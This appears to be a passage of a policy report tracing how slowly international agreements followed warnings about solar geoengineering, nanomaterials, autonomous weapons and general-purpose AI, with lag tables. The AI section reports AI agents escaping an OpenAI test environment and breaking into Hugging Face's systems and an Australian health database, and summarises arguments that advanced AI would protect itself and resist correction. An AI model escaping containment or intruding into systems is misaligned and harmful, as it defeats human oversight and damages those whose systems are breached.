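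Scientists had discussed such ideas for decades, but mostly in private or in passing. In August 2006 Paul Crutzen, the chemist who had earlier warned that fertilisers could damage the ozone layer, argued in the journal *Climatic Change* that researchers should study sulphur injection because governments were failing to cut emissions. He still much preferred emission cuts and acknowledged that the sulphur would destroy some ozone. In the same issue the climate modeller Lennart Bengtsson warned that carbon dioxide stays in the air so much longer than sulphur that people would have to continue the injections for generations.

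On 29 October 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments not to allow geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there was adequate science and a global means of control. They made an exception for small, controlled studies. Biermann and Gupta, in *A paradigm shift?*, call the decision a de facto moratorium. The decision is only a request, however, and the United States does not belong to the convention.

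Advisory bodies were nervous about solar geoengineering too. In *The International Risk Governance Council*, Morgan, Florin and colleagues (2025) recall that the council, a Swiss-based foundation that had published papers on nanotechnology since 2006, would not issue a 2010 report on solar geoengineering as an official product, so it went out under its authors' names. The report argued that a country whose harvests were failing might start cooling the planet on its own, and that other countries could not respond sensibly without prior research.

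### Two failures in Nairobi

In March 2019, Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly, which meets every two years and tries to decide by consensus, to commission an assessment of geoengineering and its governance. Legal Planet's *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN* (2024) reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed the proposal. They wanted the IPCC to do the work and solar methods to be kept separate from techniques that remove carbon dioxide. The American delegates also objected when Bolivia and the EU tried to stress precaution. According to the Salata Institute's *Perspectives on the UNEA resolution*, the Swiss reduced the proposed study to a "compilation" but still had to withdraw the draft. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) then commissioned an independent expert review, *One Atmosphere* (2023), without a mandate from governments.

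Switzerland tried again with Monaco, proposing a draft that covered only solar methods and asked for an expert group. Many more countries took part this time, and they objected to the draft for opposing reasons. The United States, supported by Saudi Arabia and Japan, wanted to leave the assessment to the World Climate Research Programme, a network of climate scientists, and to exclude ethics, security and governance. The Third World Network reports that American delegates also opposed any reference to a moratorium or a non-use agreement.

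The African countries, led by Djibouti, instead wanted the resolution to deal only with risks and to acknowledge their environment ministers' 2023 call for a global mechanism to prevent the use of solar geoengineering. They feared that an expert group would make research and outdoor experiments look legitimate. Pakistan, Mexico, Colombia and several Pacific islands broadly agreed with them. Mexico was also aggrieved that a small American company, Make Sunsets, had released balloons there without permission. The EU took a middle position, favouring a broad assessment with an explicit reference to precaution. China, India and Russia did not clearly side with anyone.

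After ten days, the draft had shrunk to a request that UNEP write a paper on options for storing existing information. African delegates rejected the role it gave to the World Meteorological Organization. American delegates would not let governments submit material before scientists had assembled neutral information. The sponsors withdrew the draft on 29 February 2024, as Malay Mail (2024) reported from Nairobi.

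Great-power opposition therefore explains the 2019 failure much better than the 2024 one. Campaigners quoted by Geoengineering Monitor (2024), including a member of the ETC Group, welcomed the withdrawal and credited African leadership. The dispute resembled the one over cloning, in which each side preferred no text to the other's. Legal Planet suggests that the major powers may have wanted to stay free to act later. That is plausible, but the United States may simply have distrusted UNEP as a venue.

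### Private money and new calls for a ban

*UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* (Hassan and Thompson, 2025) reports that nobody brought a draft to the next assembly, in December 2025. Meanwhile, research was growing. In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced £56.8 million for 21 projects on cooling the climate. That October the Israeli-American start-up Stardust Solutions raised $60 million to develop its own particles, aircraft systems and monitoring. The Centre for Future Generations' *From moratorium to mandate* reports that the company plans to sell its technology to governments. Stardust published a voluntary code of conduct in April 2026.

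Opposition also grew. African environment ministers repeated their call for a non-use agreement in July 2025, and the International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering's *African Ministers Call for a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering* puts the number of opposed countries at close to sixty. Most of these are African states, counted as opposed through that one ministerial conference. Hassan and Thompson heard a wider range of opinions in Nairobi, including from people who opposed using the technology but wanted to understand it. In April 2026 EU ministers called for a moratorium on deployment and for international talks that would also cover research, according to a Climate Home News report carried by Little Bunker (2026). India's government think tank, NITI Aayog, set up a working group on the risks, according to the newsletter *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)*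 (2026).

Much of the disagreement is now about research. In May 2026 a UNEP working paper found that solar geoengineering was not a viable response to climate change, but that further research under global oversight was prudent. A group of legal, natural and social scientists replied in November that precaution requires governments not to develop the technology at all. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises their argument that no small test could reveal what full deployment would do to the climate, so any programme large enough to find out would impose the risk it was meant to measure. The group would still allow ordinary atmospheric and climate research.

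Their argument is strong against outdoor experiments meant to prove that the technique is safe, but weaker against laboratory work and modelling. These could help governments recognise and respond to a country that began solar geoengineering alone, the danger the 2010 report described. But research also creates companies and careers that depend on continued interest in the technique. More than 250 people attended a closed summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) acknowledges that there is still no agreement on who would decide whether to use the technology. It describes two studies in which strategic competition and sovereignty tended to drive negotiations, while participants often overlooked the scientific experts.

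### Why neither risk got a treaty

The risk from self-replicating machines shrank, so they never reached an international agenda. The best evidence that it shrank is that Drexler, who had warned about them, stopped expecting an accident. His change of mind is stronger evidence than reassurance from companies selling the technology would be.

The OECD and national regulators took up the problem of toxic nanoparticles before anyone needed a treaty. Referring a risk to an existing body can also be a way of avoiding rules. African delegates suspected this in 2024, when the United States proposed referring solar geoengineering to the World Climate Research Programme. Whether a referral avoids rules depends partly on whether the body's findings reach anyone with the power to restrict the activity. OECD governments could apply the working party's tests through their chemicals laws, whereas the climate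 programme coordinates science and cannot restrict anyone.

Solar geoengineering lacks a treaty because states disagree about it, and powerful states have blocked even an assessment in the forum that most others preferred. Opponents could turn to the General Assembly, where developing countries have a majority, as Biermann and Gupta point out. They could also write a non-use treaty among themselves, as states allied with the landmine campaigners did. But the countries most able to deploy the technology could stay out of it, and any one of them could change the climate for everyone.

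### Dates and lags

Both cases are censored, meaning that no treaty has been observed for either. Solar geoengineering may still get one, so its wait continues. For nanomaterials the wait has probably ended without a treaty, so it would be misleading to count those years as if a treaty were only slow to arrive. Measuring nanotechnology's agenda lag from Drexler's book would add about 17 years, but he was warning of a different danger.

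The warning date for solar geoengineering is the date of Crutzen's article and Bengtsson's reply. The climate scientists William Kellogg and Stephen Schneider warned in 1974 that nations might come into conflict over controlling the climate, but they were discussing climate control in general. The 2010 decision counts as agenda entry because it also ordered studies of geoengineering's effects and of gaps in the rules. The biodiversity convention's members did not adopt a separate decision on the subject until 2012, and using that date would add two years to the delay. A 1977 treaty bans hostile modification of the environment, but it does not count because it permits peaceful uses.

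| | Nanomaterials, as of December 2026 | Solar geoengineering, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning date | April 2003 | August 2006 |
| Agenda entry | September 2006, by creation of the OECD working party | 29 October 2010, by decision of the biodiversity convention |
| Negotiating mandate | None | None yet |
| Binding global instrument | None | None yet |
| Agenda lag | 3 years 5 months | 4 years 2 months |
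| Treaty lag | At least 20 years | At least 16 years 1 month |
| Negotiation time | Treaty negotiations never started | Treaty negotiations never started |

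## Autonomous weapons, 2012–2026

Governments have held talks on autonomous weapons every year since 2014, whereas they could not agree even to study solar geoengineering. Veterans of the landmine campaign helped to get autonomous weapons onto the agenda of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2013, within a year of the first major report on the subject. The convention had earlier failed to ban landmines. In November 2026, its members agreed to draft a text on autonomous weapons but left open whether it would be legally binding.

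### What an autonomous weapon is

According to UN guidance cited by Jurist, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A person still launches it and may limit where it goes and what kinds of target it attacks, but does not choose the particular vehicle or person it hits. With a remotely piloted drone, an operator watches the video and decides to fire. An autonomous drone might instead compare its camera images with patterns it has learned, such as the shape of a tank, and dive when the match is close enough. The commander cannot know exactly what it will strike, or when.

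The definition, read broadly, covers guns that navies have used since about 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. Hardly anyone objects to these guns, because the target is a missile and the sea around the ship is mostly empty. Campaigners worry about machines that select people as targets in places where fighters and civilians mix. Any treaty has to separate the two kinds of weapon, and governments have never agreed on where to draw the line.

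### One year from report to mandate

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, warned in *The Guardian* in August 2007 that armies wanted to let robots decide whom to kill, and asked for international legislation. In 2009 he and other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. World Politics Review dates the activists' first efforts to 2004.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had little success until November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*. The laws of war require soldiers to tell fighters from civilians and to weigh likely civilian deaths against the military gain. Human Rights Watch doubted that a machine could make such judgements, which often depend on reading a person's intentions. It also argued that courts could not punish a robot and might have no fair grounds for punishing a commander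 who could not have foreseen its actions. It therefore called for a ban before any army had the weapons. Two days later the Pentagon issued a directive that required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but did not define those levels.

Nine organisations joined a steering committee within a month, and thirty attended a conference in London before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013. France then proposed that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) take up autonomous weapons. On 15 November 2013 its members agreed to hold a four-day meeting in May 2014.

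The issue moved quickly partly because of Human Rights Watch's role as a gatekeeper and partly because the mandate required little of governments. The CCW already met every year and could add a subject without creating anything new, and governments that disliked the idea of a ban had agreed only to attend a four-day meeting in Geneva.

### Thirteen years of talks

Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A review conference in December 2016 set up a formal group of governmental experts, which first met in November 2017 and was open to every member. In 2019 governments adopted eleven guiding principles, among them that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles mostly restated existing obligations. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, found little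 else in the group's work that could guide what states do.

Some governments supported a ban on autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would not constrain their militaries. In 2018 China said it favoured prohibiting the use of fully autonomous weapons. Its definition included only weapons that nobody could stop after launch and that could learn new behaviour on their own, and few generals would want such weapons.

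Delegates also argued over how to describe the human role. Campaigners wanted a legal requirement of "meaningful human control" over each attack. American officials preferred the term "human judgement", which a commander can exercise by choosing the weapon, the area and the time. They argued in 2018 that autonomous functions could make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. The objection to the American wording is that it could let one decision to launch cover hours of attacks that nobody reviewed. At the start of 2026 one delegation suggested that the group prohibit systems that failed either the control test or the judgement test, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring organisation.

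The most popular compromise has two tiers. In 2021, eight years after the campaign started, the ICRC proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrict the rest.

The CCW decides by consensus and has not adopted a protocol since 2003. At its review conference in December 2021, governments agreed to continue talks but not to open treaty negotiations (Al Arabiya, *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'*, 2021). Amnesty International UK mainly blamed Russia and the United States for the failure. In 2023 the members asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations (2025)).

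Supporters of a treaty turned to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and in May 2025 it held two days of consultations in New York. Later that year it asked the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in the Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations, while nine abstained. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States had supported the 2023 resolution.

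These votes made the opponents look isolated but did not remove their veto, because each resolution returned the drafting to the CCW. The Assembly could open treaty negotiations itself, as it did on cybercrime in 2019 by a much narrower vote.

### The review conference of November 2026

During one week in March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft rose from over 40 to over 70 as a group of African countries and others joined (WILPF, a women's peace organisation). The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the expert group, welcomed it as an important step (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026), but Løvold called it heavily watered down.

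In October Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed that the members negotiate a protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted twenty-five days and a draft in 2027. When the conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Russia blocked its agenda in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026)). By the middle of the week Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 governments in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), though Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting one or being open to negotiating it.

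The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing law was enough, and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions allowing any negotiations. The majority gave up one phrase after another to win the two countries over. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces these changes.

| Date | Task proposed for 2027–28 |
|---|---|
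| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
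| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

All 128 members accepted the last version. The expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The members will then decide, again by consensus, so Russia or the United States can still block a treaty.

The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that diplomacy could still produce concrete results in a divided world (Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted new law was disappointed by the outcome but thought it could have been much worse.

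Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" with no clear path to binding rules, and a Human Rights Watch official said "the technology is racing ahead" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a binding instrument. In August, Stop Killer Robots had told governments to reject any mandate that did not specify a protocol, calling such a mandate a waste of resources.

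The critics have the better case. Since 2023 the experts have gone from drafting elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself, which is some progress, but both times governments postponed the question that divides them, whether it will be binding. Thöni expects the drafters to work out which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which they allow under conditions. An agreed list would be useful even in a voluntary text, as long as it went beyond the 2019 principles.

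### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

In the same month, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, attributes this account to the American government and notes that neither side has explained how the commitment will work. The commitment is part of a wider US–China dialogue on AI and is broader than the one Xi made with President Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

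Two leaders at a summit can agree on wording more quickly than the 128 governments in Geneva, which spent a night choosing a verb. The Shenzhen statement also commits China and the United States, the leaders in military AI, which a treaty written without them could not do. But it has no published definition of a major strike, no means of verification and no legal force, and a later president could drop it. A small drone that picks out and kills one soldier would probably not count as a major strike, so the statement seems to leave out most of the weapons the campaign wants to ban.

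The two routes therefore address different dangers. The presidents were concerned that a machine could start or escalate a war between great powers, which both want to avoid. The Geneva talks are about how armies kill people once a war has begun, and both countries see an advantage in keeping their options open there. Both declined to sign the declaration of a 2026 summit on the responsible military use of AI, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. The Dutch defence minister said governments were caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain from shared limits but fears that a less scrupulous enemy would ignore them.

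### Why the landmine result did not repeat

The campaign has about as many governments behind it as the landmine campaign had at the decisive moment, but they have committed to less. The 97 signatories of the 1997 Brussels declaration had agreed to negotiate a landmine ban without its opponents. The 98 governments counted in Geneva include some that are merely open to talks, and nobody has invited them to negotiate anywhere else.

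In 2012, campaigners had no victims of autonomous weapons to cite, so Human Rights Watch had to argue from what a future weapon might do. That probably weakened public pressure, but it cannot be the main reason these weapons have not been banned, since blinding lasers had no victims either when the CCW banned them.

The wars since then have not clearly produced victims of autonomous weapons either. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made drones might have hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before without a link to an operator, but it did not confirm that they had killed anyone. Fortune (2021) mentioned reports of similar weapons in Azerbaijan's war with Armenia. The review conference in December 2021 still failed. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, an article by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, says both sides in Ukraine have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance,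 targeting and attack. Newswav describes the battlefield robots there as firmly under human control. A drone's wreckage rarely shows whether a person or a program chose the target, so campaigners can seldom show that a program chose a particular victim.

A mine is also a distinct object that governments can count and destroy, whereas autonomy is a function that an army may be able to add to an ordinary drone with new software. Inspectors who examined the drone one day would not know what program it would run the next. Sweijs and Romansky list military secrecy and the all-purpose nature of AI among the obstacles to shared rules, although they think governments could check compliance partly through reviews of how armies use the systems.

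The biggest difference from mines is military value. Mines had rarely decided a battle, but autonomous drones help armies deal with jamming, which cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that can finish the attack alone still hits its target. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that the American national security strategy of 2025 sets the goal of dominating autonomous weapons. The current wars have made the campaign's warnings more urgent, but they have also given governments stronger reasons to ignore them.

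The weapons' military value also helps explain why sympathetic governments have stayed in the CCW. After the 2021 failure, some campaigners hoped that states would write a treaty elsewhere, and ministers from Austria and New Zealand called for new law. By 2026 no separate negotiation had begun. The five countries that recently left the Mine Ban Treaty, for example, would be unlikely to give up a weapon that might compensate for a shortage of soldiers. Some observers are again recommending a separate process. A treaty without the great powers could still stigmatize the weapons, but its members would have to accept a larger military risk than members of the landmine treaty did.

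### Dates and lags

The warning date is the publication date of Sharkey's article, a public and specific warning from an expert. Counting from the activists' first efforts in 2004 would add about three years to the agenda lag, and counting from the Human Rights Watch report would cut it to one year.

The November 2026 decision counts as a negotiating mandate because governments agreed to start drafting an international text, even though the decision does not use the word "negotiate." No treaty has been adopted yet, so the case is censored. If the members finish on time and choose a protocol, the treaty lag will be about fifteen years.

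| | Autonomous weapons, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Warning date | August 2007 |
| Agenda entry | 15 November 2013, by decision of the CCW's members |
| Negotiating mandate | 21 November 2026, for an instrument of undecided legal force |
| Binding global instrument | None yet |
| Agenda lag | 6 years 3 months |
| Treaty lag | At least 13 years |
| Negotiation time | Not yet started; drafting is due in 2027 and 2028 |

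## Risks from general-purpose AI, 2014–2026

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons deal with one military use of AI, but general-purpose AI poses wider risks. Systems such as ChatGPT can write, program, do research and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves. People could use them to design weapons or break into networks, and their developers might lose control of them. The Security Council first met on AI in July 2023, nine years after a clear public warning. Governments have since held four summits, set up a UN forum and agreed on a US–China channel for incidents, but they have not started drafting a global treaty.

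### Which warning to count

In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* that if people cannot interrupt a machine, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. He meant automatic machines in general and did not name the specific technology. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good did, describing an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines than people could. But he wanted it built soon, because he thought human survival depended on it, so his article fails as a warning for the same reason as Arrhenius's work on carbon dioxide.

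A 2008 paper by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro is harder to exclude. It argued that an advanced system with almost any goal would try to protect itself and gather resources, since both would help it reach the goal. This section leaves the paper out because Omohundro addressed it to other researchers at a small conference, mainly as a design problem, but that is a weak reason. Including it would add about six years to the lag.

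The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to the public in *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, which explained how a system much more capable than people might pursue a badly chosen goal and resist correction. A newspaper article that spring by Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two physicists had warned of the danger without explaining how it would come about. Bostrom was not an AI engineer, but in January 2015 Russell, Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind and many other researchers signed an open letter on making AI safe and beneficial. The letter called for research rather than sounding an alarm, so the book is the better starting point.

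The most authoritative warning came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UN Security Council met on AI seven weeks later. Counting from the statement would make AI the fastest of the nine cases, but only because the count would start at the last warning before governments acted.

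| Warning | Time to the OECD principles, May 2019 | Time to the Security Council meeting, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener, May 1960 | 59 years | 63 years 2 months |
| Omohundro, March 2008 | 11 years 2 months | 15 years 4 months |
| Bostrom, July 2014 | 4 years 10 months | 9 years |
| Open letter, January 2015 | 4 years 4 months | 8 years 6 months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Principles already adopted | 7 weeks |

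### From AI ethics to frontier AI

The second column of the table matters almost as much as the choice of warning. In May 2019 the OECD's members and six other countries adopted principles saying that AI systems should be fair, transparent, secure and safe. They had in mind programs that recognised faces or sorted job applications. In November 2021 UNESCO's 193 members adopted a longer recommendation on the ethics of AI, which opposed using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Neither text was about Bostrom's subject, losing control of a system that can do almost any kind of intellectual work.

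OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Like Dolly the sheep, it had harmed nobody but let officials see what the technology could do. In May 2023 the leaders of the G7, the old G8 without Russia, started the Hiroshima process, a series of talks on generative AI that mainly concerned issues such as copyright and disinformation. On 18 July Britain chaired the Security Council's first meeting on AI, where the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke of possible catastrophic and existential dangers. This report counts that meeting as agenda entry. Counting the G7 decision instead would shorten the lag by two months.

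| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Summit at Bletchley Park, England | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm |
| March 2024 | First General Assembly resolution on AI, proposed by the United States | Adopted without a vote; covers civilian uses only |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | Sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks |
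| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | The first binding treaty on AI; the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration |
| August 2025 | General Assembly resolution | Created a 40-member scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | A voluntary declaration, mostly about access to AI and its economic benefits |

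Governments did not become steadily more worried. The subject of the summits changed with their names, from the first, the AI Safety Summit, to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in India. The Council of Europe convention is legally binding but contains little about the dangers described in the Bletchley declaration. It requires governments to ensure that their own uses of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but gives them more freedom over how to deal with companies, and it excludes national defence.

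### The UN in September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that act by themselves over many steps, escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open AI models. The UN's scientific panel published an account of the incident as the General Assembly opened in September, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Days earlier, the Secretary-General had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

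AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's 2026 general debate. Only five delegations had mentioned it in 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. The 2026 figure overstates how many governments were alarmed about AI, because one of the main themes was equitable access, which is a concern of governments that fear being left without it.

On 23 September France, which held the Council's rotating presidency, chaired a meeting of ministers on frontier AI, the most advanced models. The Council had discussed AI several times since 2023, but never specifically the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possible loss of human control. The French government argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical weapons. The meeting was a briefing, with nothing to vote on. The same day,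 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry took the opposite position five days later, saying the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, as the state-owned newspaper Global Times reported in *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

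The UN's Global Dialogue held its first session over two days in Geneva in July 2026, and its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the protection of children was one of the recurring themes. At the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, the next co-chairs are to work towards "common understandings" rather than draft rules. The forum's basic difficulty, according to the same commentary, is that including every country gives it legitimacy but makes substantive agreement harder.

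### The Trump–Xi channel

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI under President Joe Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former American officials argued such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses, a reason for talking that does not depend on trust.

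On 20 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents, which Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, described as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, chip export controls were kept out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, then in their eighth round (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026), so the subject had reached the presidents through officials who mostly negotiate tariffs.

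Trump's comments before he met Xi made an agreement seem unlikely. Early on 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). But at the White House, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

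The US–China summit seemed at first to have ended without a formal agreement on AI. Three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, said so on 25 September in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), and wanted the two governments to get used to talking before an emergency. Late that night the White House published the summit's results, which included a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet next by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese statement also mentioned the channel and a November dialogue, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would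 be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

Negotiators had left the details for November because they were short of time, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by 玉渊谭天, an online account linked to China's state broadcaster. It listed three aims:

- a shared classification of risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information
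- a wider framework in which more countries would have a say

Bessent described a narrower programme on the eve of the next summit. He said a dialogue in Shenzhen would be used to share testing methods and create a direct line for serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

Neither government appears to have announced that the November round took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes Trump telling NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", though "we didn't get into the definition". The next day, Bessent announced the understanding about human involvement in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's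 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports Xi's call for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but mentions neither military operations nor a session of the dialogue.

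Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the next round as due in November. It proposed that the two countries talk next about what developers must do before releasing a system. By early December the channel was an agreement with no published definition of an incident, no deadline for reporting one and no known use. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

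### What the July incident explains

Governments had planned much of the autumn's activity before the agents got out.

| Autumn 2026 | What was in place before the incident |
|---|---|
| Global Dialogue | The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and fixed sessions for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 |
| General Assembly speeches | The debate takes place every September, and attention had been growing since 2022 |
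| Security Council meeting | France's turn in the presidency follows a fixed rotation, and the Council had already taken up AI |
| US–China talks on AI | Trump and Xi agreed on them in May 2026 |
| US–China incident channel | Analysts had suggested one, but the American government apparently made its formal proposal only in September |

The incident probably changed what the two presidents discussed in the forums, but it did not create the forums or bring the presidents to the subject. A channel for reporting incidents is an obvious response to an incident, and the Chinese account of the plans for November refers specifically to models that escape or get out of control. The Council held its first session on loss of control about two months after agents had escaped, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, spoke at it. Officials could add the proposal for a reporting channel to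 a general dialogue that already existed.

Growing capabilities explain the longer trend better than the breakout of one system does. The increase from five speeches to 128 took four years, while AI went from a specialist subject to something that heads of government had used themselves. The two causes are also hard to separate, because a weaker system could not have broken out. But capabilities grew both before and after the Paris and New Delhi summits, and governments gave safety less attention there than at Bletchley. Better technology made governments likely to discuss AI, but it did not determine whether they would discuss its dangers or its profits.

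Employees and leaders of AI companies also warned of the risks. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months, but none did. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, opposed a general pause. It proposed American legislation to require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one.

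The executives' appeal resembles DuPont's decision in 1986 to accept limits on CFCs, and it met the same suspicion. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios's *AI leaders beg*, December). He objects that large companies can afford rules that would keep smaller rivals out. An executive can have that motive and still be right about the danger, as DuPont may have been. But the American government adopted DuPont's position and negotiated for it abroad. Trump said in late September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*), although the heads of several of those companies were asking for a slowdown. Their appeal brought Altman and Amodei to the Security Council and made the danger harder to dismiss, but it did not change what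 the American government would accept.

The presidents' interests best explain why they chose an incident channel. Each country worries about the other's AI systems. *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (PBS News, 2026) describes each power as seeing the other as the problem, and Bessent spoke in November of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. If an American agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack, and a warning from Washington could prevent retaliation. The channel also doesn't set either side back in the AI race, because it doesn't restrict models or chips. Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two leaders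 were still friendly in public.

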